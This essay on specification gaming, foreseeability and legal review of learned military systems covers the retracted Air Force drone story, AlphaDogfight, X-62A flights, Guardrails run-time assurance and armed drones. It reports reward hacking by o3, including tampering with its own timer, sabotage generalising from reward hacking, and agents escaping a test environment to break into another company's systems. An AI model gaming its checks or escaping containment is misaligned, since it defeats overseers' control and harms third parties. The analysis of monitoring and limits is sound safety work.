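The best-known military example of specification gaming is a simulated drone test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it in May 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, which the programmer Willison (2023) quotes, the drone had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave final approval for each strike. In this account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone treated refusals as interference with its mission and attacked the operator. The Irish Times' *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) repeated the claim on 2 June.

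Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke". An update to The War Zone's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full Terminator in Air Force test* reports that he called the story a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military and said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". The Air Force said the remarks had been "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone 'Attacked' Operator*. The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way, or of how likely such behaviour is.

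The hypothetical is useful for working out what training would need to produce the behaviour. The simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone can hit, let the drone fire without approval, and keep rewarding it for destroying missile sites after the operator's death. A developer can check for all three conditions before training starts. If the weapon physically cannot fire without approval, the drone gains nothing by killing the operator, because no further approvals will come. The thought experiment is frightening mainly because the human's decision is only a message that the drone can disregard.

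### Reward hacking in current models

In recent AI, measurements of specification gaming, which researchers usually call reward hacking, come from general-purpose language models, not weapons. Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*, a machine-written summary last updated in January 2026, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 1 to 2 per cent of task attempts by OpenAI's model o3. The rate was 43 times higher when the model could see how the task was scored. In one case, o3 modified the timer used to evaluate it.

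From a rate like this, a developer can predict that this type of failure will occur, but not which tasks it will affect. If each attempt carried an independent 1 per cent chance of hacking, the chance of at least one case in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At 2 per cent, it would be about 87 per cent. A developer who planned to run thousands of tasks should have expected dozens of cases.

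These figures are second-hand, and o3 dates from 2025, so they do not show how often models in late 2026 cheat. The summary also says hacking is mathematically inevitable for imperfect proxies, but *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* did not prove that. Training may never find a harmful way to raise the score, even if one exists.

The same summary reports a 2025 finding by Anthropic that is more troubling for anyone trying to predict a system's behaviour. Models that had learned to hack rewards in training also misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage in 12 per cent of cases. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable in that setting, reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent. There is little reason to expect misbehaviour to spread this way in a small network that only steers a drone, since it has no general knowledge of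 sabotage to draw on. There is more reason to expect it in a weapon built around a large language model.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking test left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. KQED reported that nobody had told them to do this.

### Does a known type of failure make the next case foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A weapon's developer could face a similar accusation. If the launcher drone fires at wrecks, the developer may reply that no drone has done so before. The accuser will answer that developers have known about specification gaming since at least 2016.

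There is good evidence that reasoning about a type of failure can lead people to particular cases of it. Langosco and colleagues based their cheese maze, and another task with keys and chests, on proposals that other researchers had published in 2019 and 2020, before the experiments. The keys-and-chests agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

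Hamilton made a similar point when he corrected the drone story, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. If a drone in a real programme ever attacked its operator for this reason, the Air Force would find it hard to claim that nobody could have imagined it. Courts in negligence cases also often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

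The reply is that this type of failure is too broad to be a useful warning. Almost any written reward has some loophole, and almost any set of training scenarios keeps something constant. If that were enough to make a failure foreseeable, every failure of a learned system would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careless developers from careful ones. Loopholes also look obvious afterwards. Even researchers who were looking for goal misgeneralization were surprised that the maze agent kept heading for the corner after the cheese's position began to vary.

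I think this reply shows that developers shouldn't be blamed for every loophole, but it doesn't excuse them for the ones an ordinary check would have revealed. Developers are to blame if knowing about this type of loophole would have led a competent developer to a practical test that exposed the case. The wreck clearly meets that standard, because the developer only had to watch some high-scoring flights or count the hits on each launcher. The parked lorries are a harder case, but a developer who listed everything the simulator kept constant would probably have included parking places. Even a competent developer might still miss a correlation as odd as the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

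Even then, the developer knows that tests have probably missed something, which is a reason to limit the drone's effects as well, for example by giving it fewer missiles or a smaller area to operate in. Those limits would have worked without anyone knowing about the particular loophole, so its obscurity does not excuse a developer who left them out.

OpenAI's response to the lawsuit shows why it is hard for a developer to defend itself by saying that a problem is common. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesperson objects that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a fair complaint about who gets sued, but the spokesperson also concedes that the challenge is well known. Although a boat circling in a lagoon would be only a remote warning of a break-in,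 an escape from the test environment is one of the first things to guard against when the agents inside have been told to hack.

A commander who receives the launcher drone knows much less about it than its developer does, which matters under the reasonable-commander standard covered in the discussion of the Patriot. The commander could learn almost nothing from the average score about how the drone would handle lorries under trees. A list of what stayed the same in every training scenario would be more useful, and the developer could produce one from the simulator's settings.

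## AlphaDogfight and tactics nobody programmed

In 2019 and 2020, eight teams built programs for simulated air combat, and the best of them learned from rewards much as the hypothetical launcher drone does. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which wanted to try machine-learning pilots in a simulator before putting any in a real jet, sponsored the work. The winning program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It relied on a head-on gun attack that its developers had not programmed and that pilots do not practise.

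### The rules of the fight

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran. The teams ranged from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees. In the November 2019 and January 2020 trials, they fought only opponents that APL supplied. In the August 2020 final, they also fought each other, and the champion fought a human pilot.

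Each fight in the final was between two simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023), an account of Lockheed Martin's entry, gives the rules. Each program received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and within one degree of where its nose pointed. The damage per second rose linearly from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it flew below 1,000 feet. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

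Before competing, teams could practise against APL's opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile. A scripted opponent matched the state of the fight to a stored response. The most advanced had learned by fighting copies of itself.

### Self-play and curriculum learning

Self-play trains a program against its own earlier versions, so its opponents improve as it does. APL's software repeated four steps:

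1. It kept a library of frozen earlier versions of the agent.
2. The newest version fought opponents drawn from the library. The software picked strong ones more often, using the Elo ratings familiar from chess, but weaker ones still turned up.
3. At intervals it calculated the newest version's share of wins.
4. When that share reached a target, the software added a frozen copy to the library and went on training the next version.

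The mixture of opponents keeps an agent from learning to beat only one style of flying.

An untrained agent that moves the controls at random hardly ever holds an opponent within one degree of its nose, so the final score gives it almost nothing to learn from. Curriculum learning therefore starts with an easier task and moves towards the real one in steps. APL combined the two methods. Each time an agent reached the target share of wins, the software also made the scenario one step more like the full dogfight.

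The usual alternative is reward shaping, which gives the agent extra points along the way, as CoastRunners did. DeMay and colleagues warn that this tends to encourage behaviour that is "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". It can also prevent the agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has already written part of the solution.

### Lockheed Martin's shaped rewards

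Lockheed Martin used shaping heavily. Its agent consisted of three separately trained networks and a fourth that chose among them ten times a second. One of the three specialised in reaching the "control zone", the area behind an opponent where a pursuer cannot be shaken off. The other two specialised in shooting, and one was more aggressive than the other.

Let θ be the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, and φ the angle between the opponent's tail and the agent, both divided by 180 degrees so that they run from 0 to 1. The control-zone network earned a position reward of

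(θ − 2)·S(φ) − θ + 1,

where S switches smoothly from 0 behind the opponent to 1 in front of it. Pointing at the opponent from directly behind is worth 1, and pointing at it head-on is worth −1. For the shooting networks, the engineers replaced this term with −θ^(4/9), which depends only on where the nose points and has its best value, zero, in both positions. As Pope and colleagues explain, these networks therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. They did lose points whenever the opponent had them in its sights, so a head-on attack had a price.

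### The final rounds

| Match | Fights | Kills |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v Aurora Flight Sciences | 20 | 17–2 |
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v PhysicsAI | 20 | 13–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v Lockheed Martin | 20 | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v human F-16 pilot | 5 | 5–0 |

The human pilot, call sign "Banger", was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He flew with a virtual-reality headset. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by Heron's program, Falco, and none by Banger. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the same course 5–0 in a separate match.

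Falco typically turned straight towards its opponent, fired as the two aircraft closed, and veered away at the last moment. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Banger had watched it do this in earlier rounds and tried to dodge, but the program got behind him. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," he said during the broadcast (Pressman, 2020, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*).

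In the fifth fight Banger turned hard out of the plane in which the two aircraft were manoeuvring, survived the first passes and took the fight down towards the 1,000-foot floor. This was sensible, because in earlier trials Heron's programs had hit the floor almost half the time when on the defensive, a Heron engineer says in Aviation Week's *DARPA*. But Heron had since focused on fixing that fault, and Banger lost after a long turning fight at a simulated 9 g.

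### Why pilots do not train for the head-on shot

Navy training rules forbid gun shots from the front because two aircraft aiming at each other can easily collide. Aviation Week describes training rules that also require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart, a limit both sides in the simulation routinely broke. Banger thought years of following such rules had given him habits the program could exploit.

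The shot would be difficult even without the rules. The Navy commander estimates that at normal closing speeds a pilot has about three seconds to judge the range, aim ahead of the target, fire and avoid a crash. A pilot who hits the target at very close range may then fly into the wreckage.

### A discovery, or a product of the rules or the reward?

In Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020), Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, described the tactic's probable origin. Heron rewarded its programs mainly for pointing at the target and getting close to it, and trained them in a league against one another. As they all mastered conventional manoeuvring, more fights ended in draws. The programs that still won many fights had found they could open with a head-on shot at the merge, the point where the two aircraft meet, and Heron selected the winners. "We never told it to shoot on the merge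 like that," Darcey said.

There is a good case that this was a real discovery. Falco scored 213 kills and lost 16 times against other teams' and APL's programs. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, another competitor, reported that pilots had told its researchers that getting behind the opponent was critical (GTRI, 2020), so the winning tactic did not come from the usual advice. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at a lone enemy.

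Tactics that emerge in simulated competition can also work outside simulation. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, rewarded simulated drones mainly for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of an opponent. The drones learned to overtake and block, and the trained networks then flew real drones without further training. But motion-capture cameras supplied each real drone with its opponent's position, so the experiment does not show how well such tactics work when that information is poor.

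Falco had perfect information too, and needed it to aim. At 1,000 feet, an error of 17 feet in the opponent's position would put the aim off by about one degree, which could spoil a shot. In the simulation Falco only had to point its nose at the opponent, while a real gunner must also allow for the time bullets take to arrive.

The scoring rule also rewarded close passes. If two aircraft approach head-on at constant speed, about 23 per cent of the available damage comes between 800 and 500 feet. Lockheed Martin's program tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's continued. Pope and colleagues do not include collision among the ways a fight could end.

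The reward affected how much risk Falco took. Heron's Ben Bell says in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, so it would take a head-on pass with a 51 per cent chance of a kill. If every pass killed one side or the other, an aircraft would survive five such passes only 3.5 per cent of the time (0.51⁵). In a contest, the next fight starts with a new aircraft. An air force would not accept such odds for a crewed F-16, though it might for a cheap drone. Bell said that Heron could make the program more cautious.

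All three explanations are probably partly right. Lockheed Martin's networks are the best evidence for the influence of the reward, because they learned in the same simulator with the same information, yet one pursued the opponent's tail while two attacked from any side. The comparison is imperfect, because those two also started their practice fights with one aircraft already in the other's sights. Measuring how much the simulator's rules contributed would require retraining the programs with noisy sensors, real ballistics and a penalty for collisions. Pope and colleagues left imperfect information to future work. Until the programs are retrained this way, the head-on shot is promising for combat but proven only in the contest.

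Falco's head-on attacks also have something in common with specification gaming. DARPA had hoped to show pilots that software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, but the score counted kills, and Falco got most of its kills without much manoeuvring. But Falco could manoeuvre conventionally when an opponent declined the head-on pass, so the score did not overstate its ability.

### What the developers could have foreseen

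By the last day, Heron had good reason to expect a win. Falco had won 93 per cent of its decided fights in the final event, and at that rate it would win five in a row about 70 per cent of the time. The forecast was still uncertain because those fights were against other programs, and a human is a different kind of opponent.

Heron had not predicted before training how Falco would win, though some of it was predictable. The simulated gun hit whatever the nose pointed at, near-collisions carried no penalty, and the reward, as Darcey describes it, did not depend on the direction of attack. A pilot who read those rules could have noticed which of the usual constraints were missing, and an engineer would have known that trained agents tend to exploit such gaps.

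The tactic was easy to see once training was over. Banger knew about it before his first fight because he had watched the earlier rounds. A legal reviewer could also watch recorded fights, so "nobody programmed it" is a poor excuse for missing behaviour that appears in most of them, though a better one when only an unusual opponent provokes the behaviour.

When training their agent, Lockheed Martin's engineers multiplied the aircraft's health by ten to give the shooting networks more practice, and they did not let the agent see how much health its opponent had left. In the final, the agent often gave up a nearly won exchange to get into a better position for the next one. The engineers suspect that these two choices caused this behavior, but they made the connection only after losing.

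The engineers also could not reliably predict the result of a single fight by replaying it. Given the same inputs, the same network produced outputs that differed by about 0.000001 on different types of graphics processor. The simulation repeated its calculations 50 times a second, and the differences sometimes grew until a win became a loss. The engineers dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places. An accident investigator could have the same problem when replaying a frozen network on hardware different from the original.

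Developers can influence how an agent wins without scripting its tactics. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained agents to fly simulated F-16s in two-against-two fights. In preliminary tests, agents rewarded individually pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. The researchers then rewarded each pair for its combined position. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched the recordings recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. The opponents followed fixed rules and all the aircraft stayed at one altitude, so the agents may have learned habits that an adaptive enemy could exploit.

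### When the manner of winning matters in law

In a fight between two military aircraft over empty sea, it hardly matters legally whether the attack comes from the front or from behind. The enemy fighter is a military objective either way, and none of the four treaty provisions discussed at the start prescribes a manoeuvre. The extra danger of a head-on pass falls mainly on the attacker's own side. As with a chess program, it is enough to predict the result without predicting each move.

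Near an airliner or over a town, the expected civilian harm depends on how the program fights, because bullets that miss keep going and a collision brings down two aircraft instead of one. The commander has to weigh that harm under Article 51(5)(b) and minimise it under Article 57. Two programs with identical 5–0 records could pose very different risks to civilians if one usually fired upwards and the other usually dived at its opponent with houses below.

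A commander cannot learn from the AlphaDogfight results which kind of program Falco is. The fights involved two aircraft and no civilians, and a shot had no effect beyond 3,000 feet. Lockheed Martin's networks received data only about their own aircraft and the opponent, so they could not have detected or avoided an airliner. A penalty for endangering civilians could not have changed that without new inputs and training scenarios.

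A commander would not need to predict every turn, but it would help to know how low the program tends to fly, how much airspace it uses and in which directions it fires. Testers could measure all of this from recorded fights. Firm limits would be better, but penalising a behaviour in training does not guarantee that the program will avoid it. Lockheed Martin penalised low flying, and some versions of its agent still lost up to 5 in 100 fights against a given opponent by going below the minimum altitude. The version it entered never did so in 300 test fights, but by the calculation in the first section, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent.

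Dantas and colleagues used a design better suited to firm limits. Their learned network controlled only the engagement, and hand-written rules for collision avoidance and returning to base could override it. If similar rules kept an aircraft above a set height and inside airspace closed to civilian traffic, even when the network was about to win, a commander could reasonably launch it without knowing whether it would attack head-on or from behind.

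## Learned pilots aboard the X-62A fighter

AlphaDogfight was part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme that aimed to move learned pilots from simulators into real aircraft. In December 2022, ACE agents flew a full-size fighter, the X-62A, for the first time. In September 2023, an agent flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, using only simulated weapons and with a safety pilot aboard the X-62A.

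### From the simulator to the aircraft

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. Agents send it commands just as they would to a simulated aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), four organisations supplied agents for the first flights. One was Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems, the winner of the 2020 contest. DARPA had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it, which saved a year or more.

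Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran the programme, said the team had no major issues but did find "some differences compared to simulation-based results", as he had expected. DARPA did not say what the differences were or how large they were. This is the most important missing detail for a lawyer, because most of the evidence about a learned weapon would have to come from simulation.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Some changes probably added new abilities, so the line count does not measure the gap between simulation and flight. TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023 and says the team reprogrammed the agents almost daily. The 21 flights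 were therefore not repeated trials of one system. If a weapon's developers worked this way, reviewers would constantly have to decide which software changes require a new legal review, a question the delegates in Geneva discussed.

### The dogfights of September 2023

The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. They still stayed much farther apart than the aircraft in the 2020 simulation, where Heron's program sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent.

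The safety pilots could disconnect the agent at any time, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Officials also said the agents broke none of the training rules. This record may be partly due to what TWZ calls "safety trips", code that defined the permitted flight envelope and helped to prevent collisions. It is not clear from the published accounts how often the trips intervened. If they did so often, they deserve more credit for the record than the agents do.

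The record is also short. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of the 21 flights and the software had stayed the same, the true rate of interventions could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, by the method in the first section. Officials withheld the win–loss record for national security reasons, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Shield AI's president told TWZ that its agent wins 99.9 per cent of engagements, but he did not say against which opponents or whether the engagements were simulated.

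The flights that DARPA's *ACE* describes continued in 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft that May as it chased a crewed jet at more than 550 miles per hour. His ride showed that the Air Force trusted the whole arrangement, including the pilot who could take over.

Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said there was "not currently a civil or military pathway" for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems because they are difficult to understand and verify. (The section on civil aviation's rules explains why the usual certification methods do not fit.) The X-62A could fly with an uncertified agent because a person on board could switch the agent off. An uncrewed weapon would need some other means of doing this.

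### What the flights left out about targeting

The agents did not have to find their opponent. Air Force test pilot Gregory Search writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the agent received all the data it needed from the adversary aircraft. The Air Force later disclosed that the two jets had exchanged data throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*.

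An enemy would not send its position, so the agent would need sensors. Search lists some of their faults: radar warning receivers raise false alarms, radar readings of range and speed can be ambiguous, and infrared cameras lose aircraft that contrast too little with the sky. The opponent's state can be described in fewer than 100 numbers, but real sensors could produce megabits of data every second, and designers would have to decide how to process that data before it reaches the agent.

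The flights are therefore good evidence that a learned agent can fly a fighter close to another aircraft, but almost no evidence about whether it can choose a lawful target. The agent had only one possible opponent, which people had already identified for it. Because the shots were simulated, the flights also could not test whether a real shot would hit an airliner behind the target or drop debris on a town, or whether the head-on gun attack from the 2020 contest would work with real bullets.

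### How Guardrails limits a pilot

Run-time assurance uses a simpler, trusted monitor that can override a complex controller before it crosses a set limit. F-16s already have one such system, which predicts when the jet is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe a more gradual system called Guardrails, which they tested on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot, not a learned agent, flew all of those tests.

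Guardrails starts from a safety function h(x), where x is the aircraft's state, including its position, attitude and g-load. h is positive when the aircraft is within its limits. For an altitude floor, h is the aircraft's height above the floor, H − H_min. For a geofence, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross, h is based on the distance to the boundary. To enforce several limits at once, the software uses the smallest of their h values.

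A jet can have a positive h and still be unable to avoid breaking its limits, for example when it is in a steep dive ten feet above the altitude floor. The designers therefore choose a backup manoeuvre, which on the X-62A was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. The software repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began that manoeuvre immediately. The safe set contains every state from which the aircraft could complete the manoeuvre without breaking a limit. The margin h_I is the smallest value h would reach during the manoeuvre, or a lower value if the manoeuvre would not end in a safe condition.

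The software then mixes two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I)).

The blending parameter λ rises from almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how early the system begins to intervene. If the aircraft starts in the safe set and moves as the model predicts, it provably never leaves, because at the edge the backup is already flying the manoeuvre that keeps it inside.

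The proof belongs to the theory of control barrier functions. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where h is the aircraft's margin from a limit, α is an increasing function and α(0) = 0. The closer the aircraft is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If α(h) were 0.1h per second, a jet 1,000 feet above its floor could descend at up to 100 feet per second, but a jet 100 feet above it could descend at only 10. An aircraft can only turn or pull up so hard, and Molnar and colleagues note that capping the commands to allow for this loses the formal guarantee. Guardrails avoids this problem by using a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can fly. Molnar and colleagues tested their designs only in simulation.

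### An altitude floor worked through

Suppose a commander sets an altitude floor for a learned agent, and the backup manoeuvre is a wings-level pull-up at 2 g, which is simpler to calculate than a turn. Gravity cancels one g, so the aircraft accelerates upward at about 32 feet per second squared. In a shallow dive, an aircraft descending at v feet per second therefore loses about v²/64 feet before it levels off. Let β be 0.005 per foot, and suppose the agent keeps requesting 0.5 g, which would steepen the dive.

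| Height above floor | Descent rate | Height the pull-up needs | Margin h_I | λ | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 160 ft/s | 400 ft | 600 ft | 0.05 | 0.6 g |
| 500 ft | 160 ft/s | 400 ft | 100 ft | 0.61 | 1.4 g |
| 400 ft | 160 ft/s | 400 ft | 0 | 1 | 2 g |
| 1,000 ft | 320 ft/s | 1,600 ft | −600 ft | 1 | 2 g, but too late |

In the second row the agent still commands a dive, but the mixed command is above 1 g and the descent begins to slow. The last row shows that height alone is a poor test, because the aircraft is as high as in the first row but can no longer avoid dropping 600 feet below the floor. A system running from a safe start would have intervened long before the aircraft reached this state.

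A person can predict that the aircraft will stay above the floor without knowing why the agent commands a dive or what it will do next. But the prediction depends on the aircraft's performance. If the jet delivered only 90 per cent of the assumed upward acceleration, the pull-up from 160 feet per second would take 444 feet instead of 400, and the jet would drop 44 feet below the floor. A half-second delay would add another 80 feet. A careful developer would set the floor in the software a few hundred feet above the one the commander needs.

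### Fourteen tests with a human pilot

The Test Pilot School flew 14 test points on five flights. In one, the pilot pulled hard on the stick against a limit of 4 g. In another, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the two altitudes, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. In a geofence test, the pilot flew at the boundary until Guardrails turned the jet parallel to it, then spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards the forbidden side. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break through a geofence and a floor and exceed the g-limits for ten minutes.

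Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, although the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Their software capped the commanded load but assumed a simpler response than the aircraft's real controls gave. Because DARPA has not described the differences it found between model and flight, this is the best-documented example of such a gap on the X-62A. The brief excess did no harm, but a weapon that strayed slightly over a border could cause a serious incident.

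The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control shifted between pilot and backup. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the designers wanted the pilot to keep some authority. That compromise would be less justified with a learned agent.

If the 14 successes are treated as random trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. Most of the assurance must therefore come from the proof, which applies to a simplified model of the aircraft. The model treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and leaves out changes in airspeed, even though the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues point to earlier work in which simplified models gave practical guarantees for drones and walking robots. That is encouraging, but a developer would still have to show how large the model's errors can get on a particular aircraft in bad weather.

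The method should work with a learned agent, because the proof assumes little about who or what issues the commands. A pilot who deliberately tries to break the limits is also a demanding test. But an agent can change its commands faster than a pilot can move a stick, and one that trained with Guardrails switched on might learn to fly along a limit whenever that gave it an advantage. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School put another company's agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

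### Which legal limits can software enforce?

A limit can be written as a safety function if the aircraft can measure everything in it. Several limits in the December 2025 draft from Geneva meet this condition.

| Limit | Possible safety function | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Distance to the boundary | Navigation |
| Altitude | Height above the floor | Altimeter |
| Duration | Time left minus time needed to get home | Clock, fuel, wind |
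| No-fire zone | Distance from the zone to anywhere the shot could land | Map, weapon data |
| Recent human approval | Maximum age of an approval minus its actual age | Data link |
| No attacks on civilians | None, because no instrument measures civilian status | |
| No excessive harm | None, because the law gives no formula | |

Even the measurable limits need margins. Search notes that without GPS, an aircraft's position estimate can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. After two hours the error could be 1.6 nautical miles, about three kilometres, so the software's boundary would have to lie at least that far inside the legal one. A map of no-fire zones can protect fixed sites such as hospitals, but not ambulances on the road, because they move.

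A geofence around an aircraft also does not contain its missiles. Guardrails works because the jet can always turn away, but a fired bullet has no backup manoeuvre, and neither does a missile that nobody can recall. A firm limit on effects must therefore apply before release, by blocking any shot that could reach a forbidden place. For a long-range missile, that rule might block almost every shot over a populated region. A commander who finds it too strict has to rely instead on the missile having a low error rate.

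A developer could try to account for civilians by using a recogniser's score, for instance by allowing an attack only if the software gives at least a 95 per cent probability that the object is military. The developer could then prove that the weapon never fires below that score, but this would not prove that there are no civilians in the vehicle it attacks. As with the Air Force's missile recogniser, the score can be high when the answer is wrong, and a run-time monitor that relied on the same score would not detect the error.

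Excessive harm is difficult to judge for a different reason. A sensor that counted every civilian near a bridge could not measure the value of destroying the bridge. That value depends on the wider battle, and it can fall to almost nothing while the weapon is in the air if the enemy retreats by another road. A commander could set a ceiling, such as no attack if more than two civilians are within 100 metres, and software could enforce it given a reliable count. But the ceiling would reflect the commander's judgement about one target at one time, and it might still allow excessive harm if the target had little value. An approval that expired after a few minutes would at least make someone reassess the attack.

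### Successors and armed drones in 2026

The programme's successors have started to guide the aircraft with live sensor data instead of a data link. In April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used data from an infrared pod to intercept a T-38 training jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights, but the company does not give the number of failed attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated. The published accounts do not describe any test of whether the agent could tell the T-38 from a civilian aircraft.

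DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, under a programme called VENOM. A pilot stays on board and can take control with a switch. These jets will test agents for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which covers combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it. One will be how to identify targets, because a pilot cannot check them by eye at such distances.

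The US Air Force has meanwhile begun firing missiles from uncrewed fighters, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In July 2026 it announced that Anduril's YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) quotes Anduril as saying that its software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November over the China Lake range, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). A crash in the California desert had grounded the YFQ-42A for about a month in the spring.

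Both types are in production. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 by 2032. It hopes to field the first by 2030. Three companies are competing to supply the software that flies them, and public accounts do not reveal how much of it is learned.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* says that these drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that a human operator will make every decision to release one. If so, they are not autonomous weapon systems. But it also quotes General Dale White as saying that they can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". That could mean that the drone carries out the firing steps after a person has approved a particular target. It could also mean that a pilot approves a type of target and a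 block of airspace in advance, which would make the drone an autonomous weapon system.

Both American shots were at digital targets, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) confirms this for the second. Australia and Türkiye have hit real target aircraft with missiles fired from their own drones. A digital target works for testing whether a missile leaves the aircraft safely and follows its instructions, but the tester has already decided what the target is. In combat, an operator who approves a shot beyond the line of sight will depend on the track on the screen and on the sensors and software that labelled it hostile.

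## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns and foreseeable failure

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot surface-to-air missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied airmen. The crews' screens had shown the aircraft as enemy missiles. Engineers had written the Patriot's classification rules by hand, so machine learning played no part. The two cases are a useful baseline because anyone with access to the rules could have read them and tested them on recorded flights before the war.

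### A Tornado that fitted the profile of a missile

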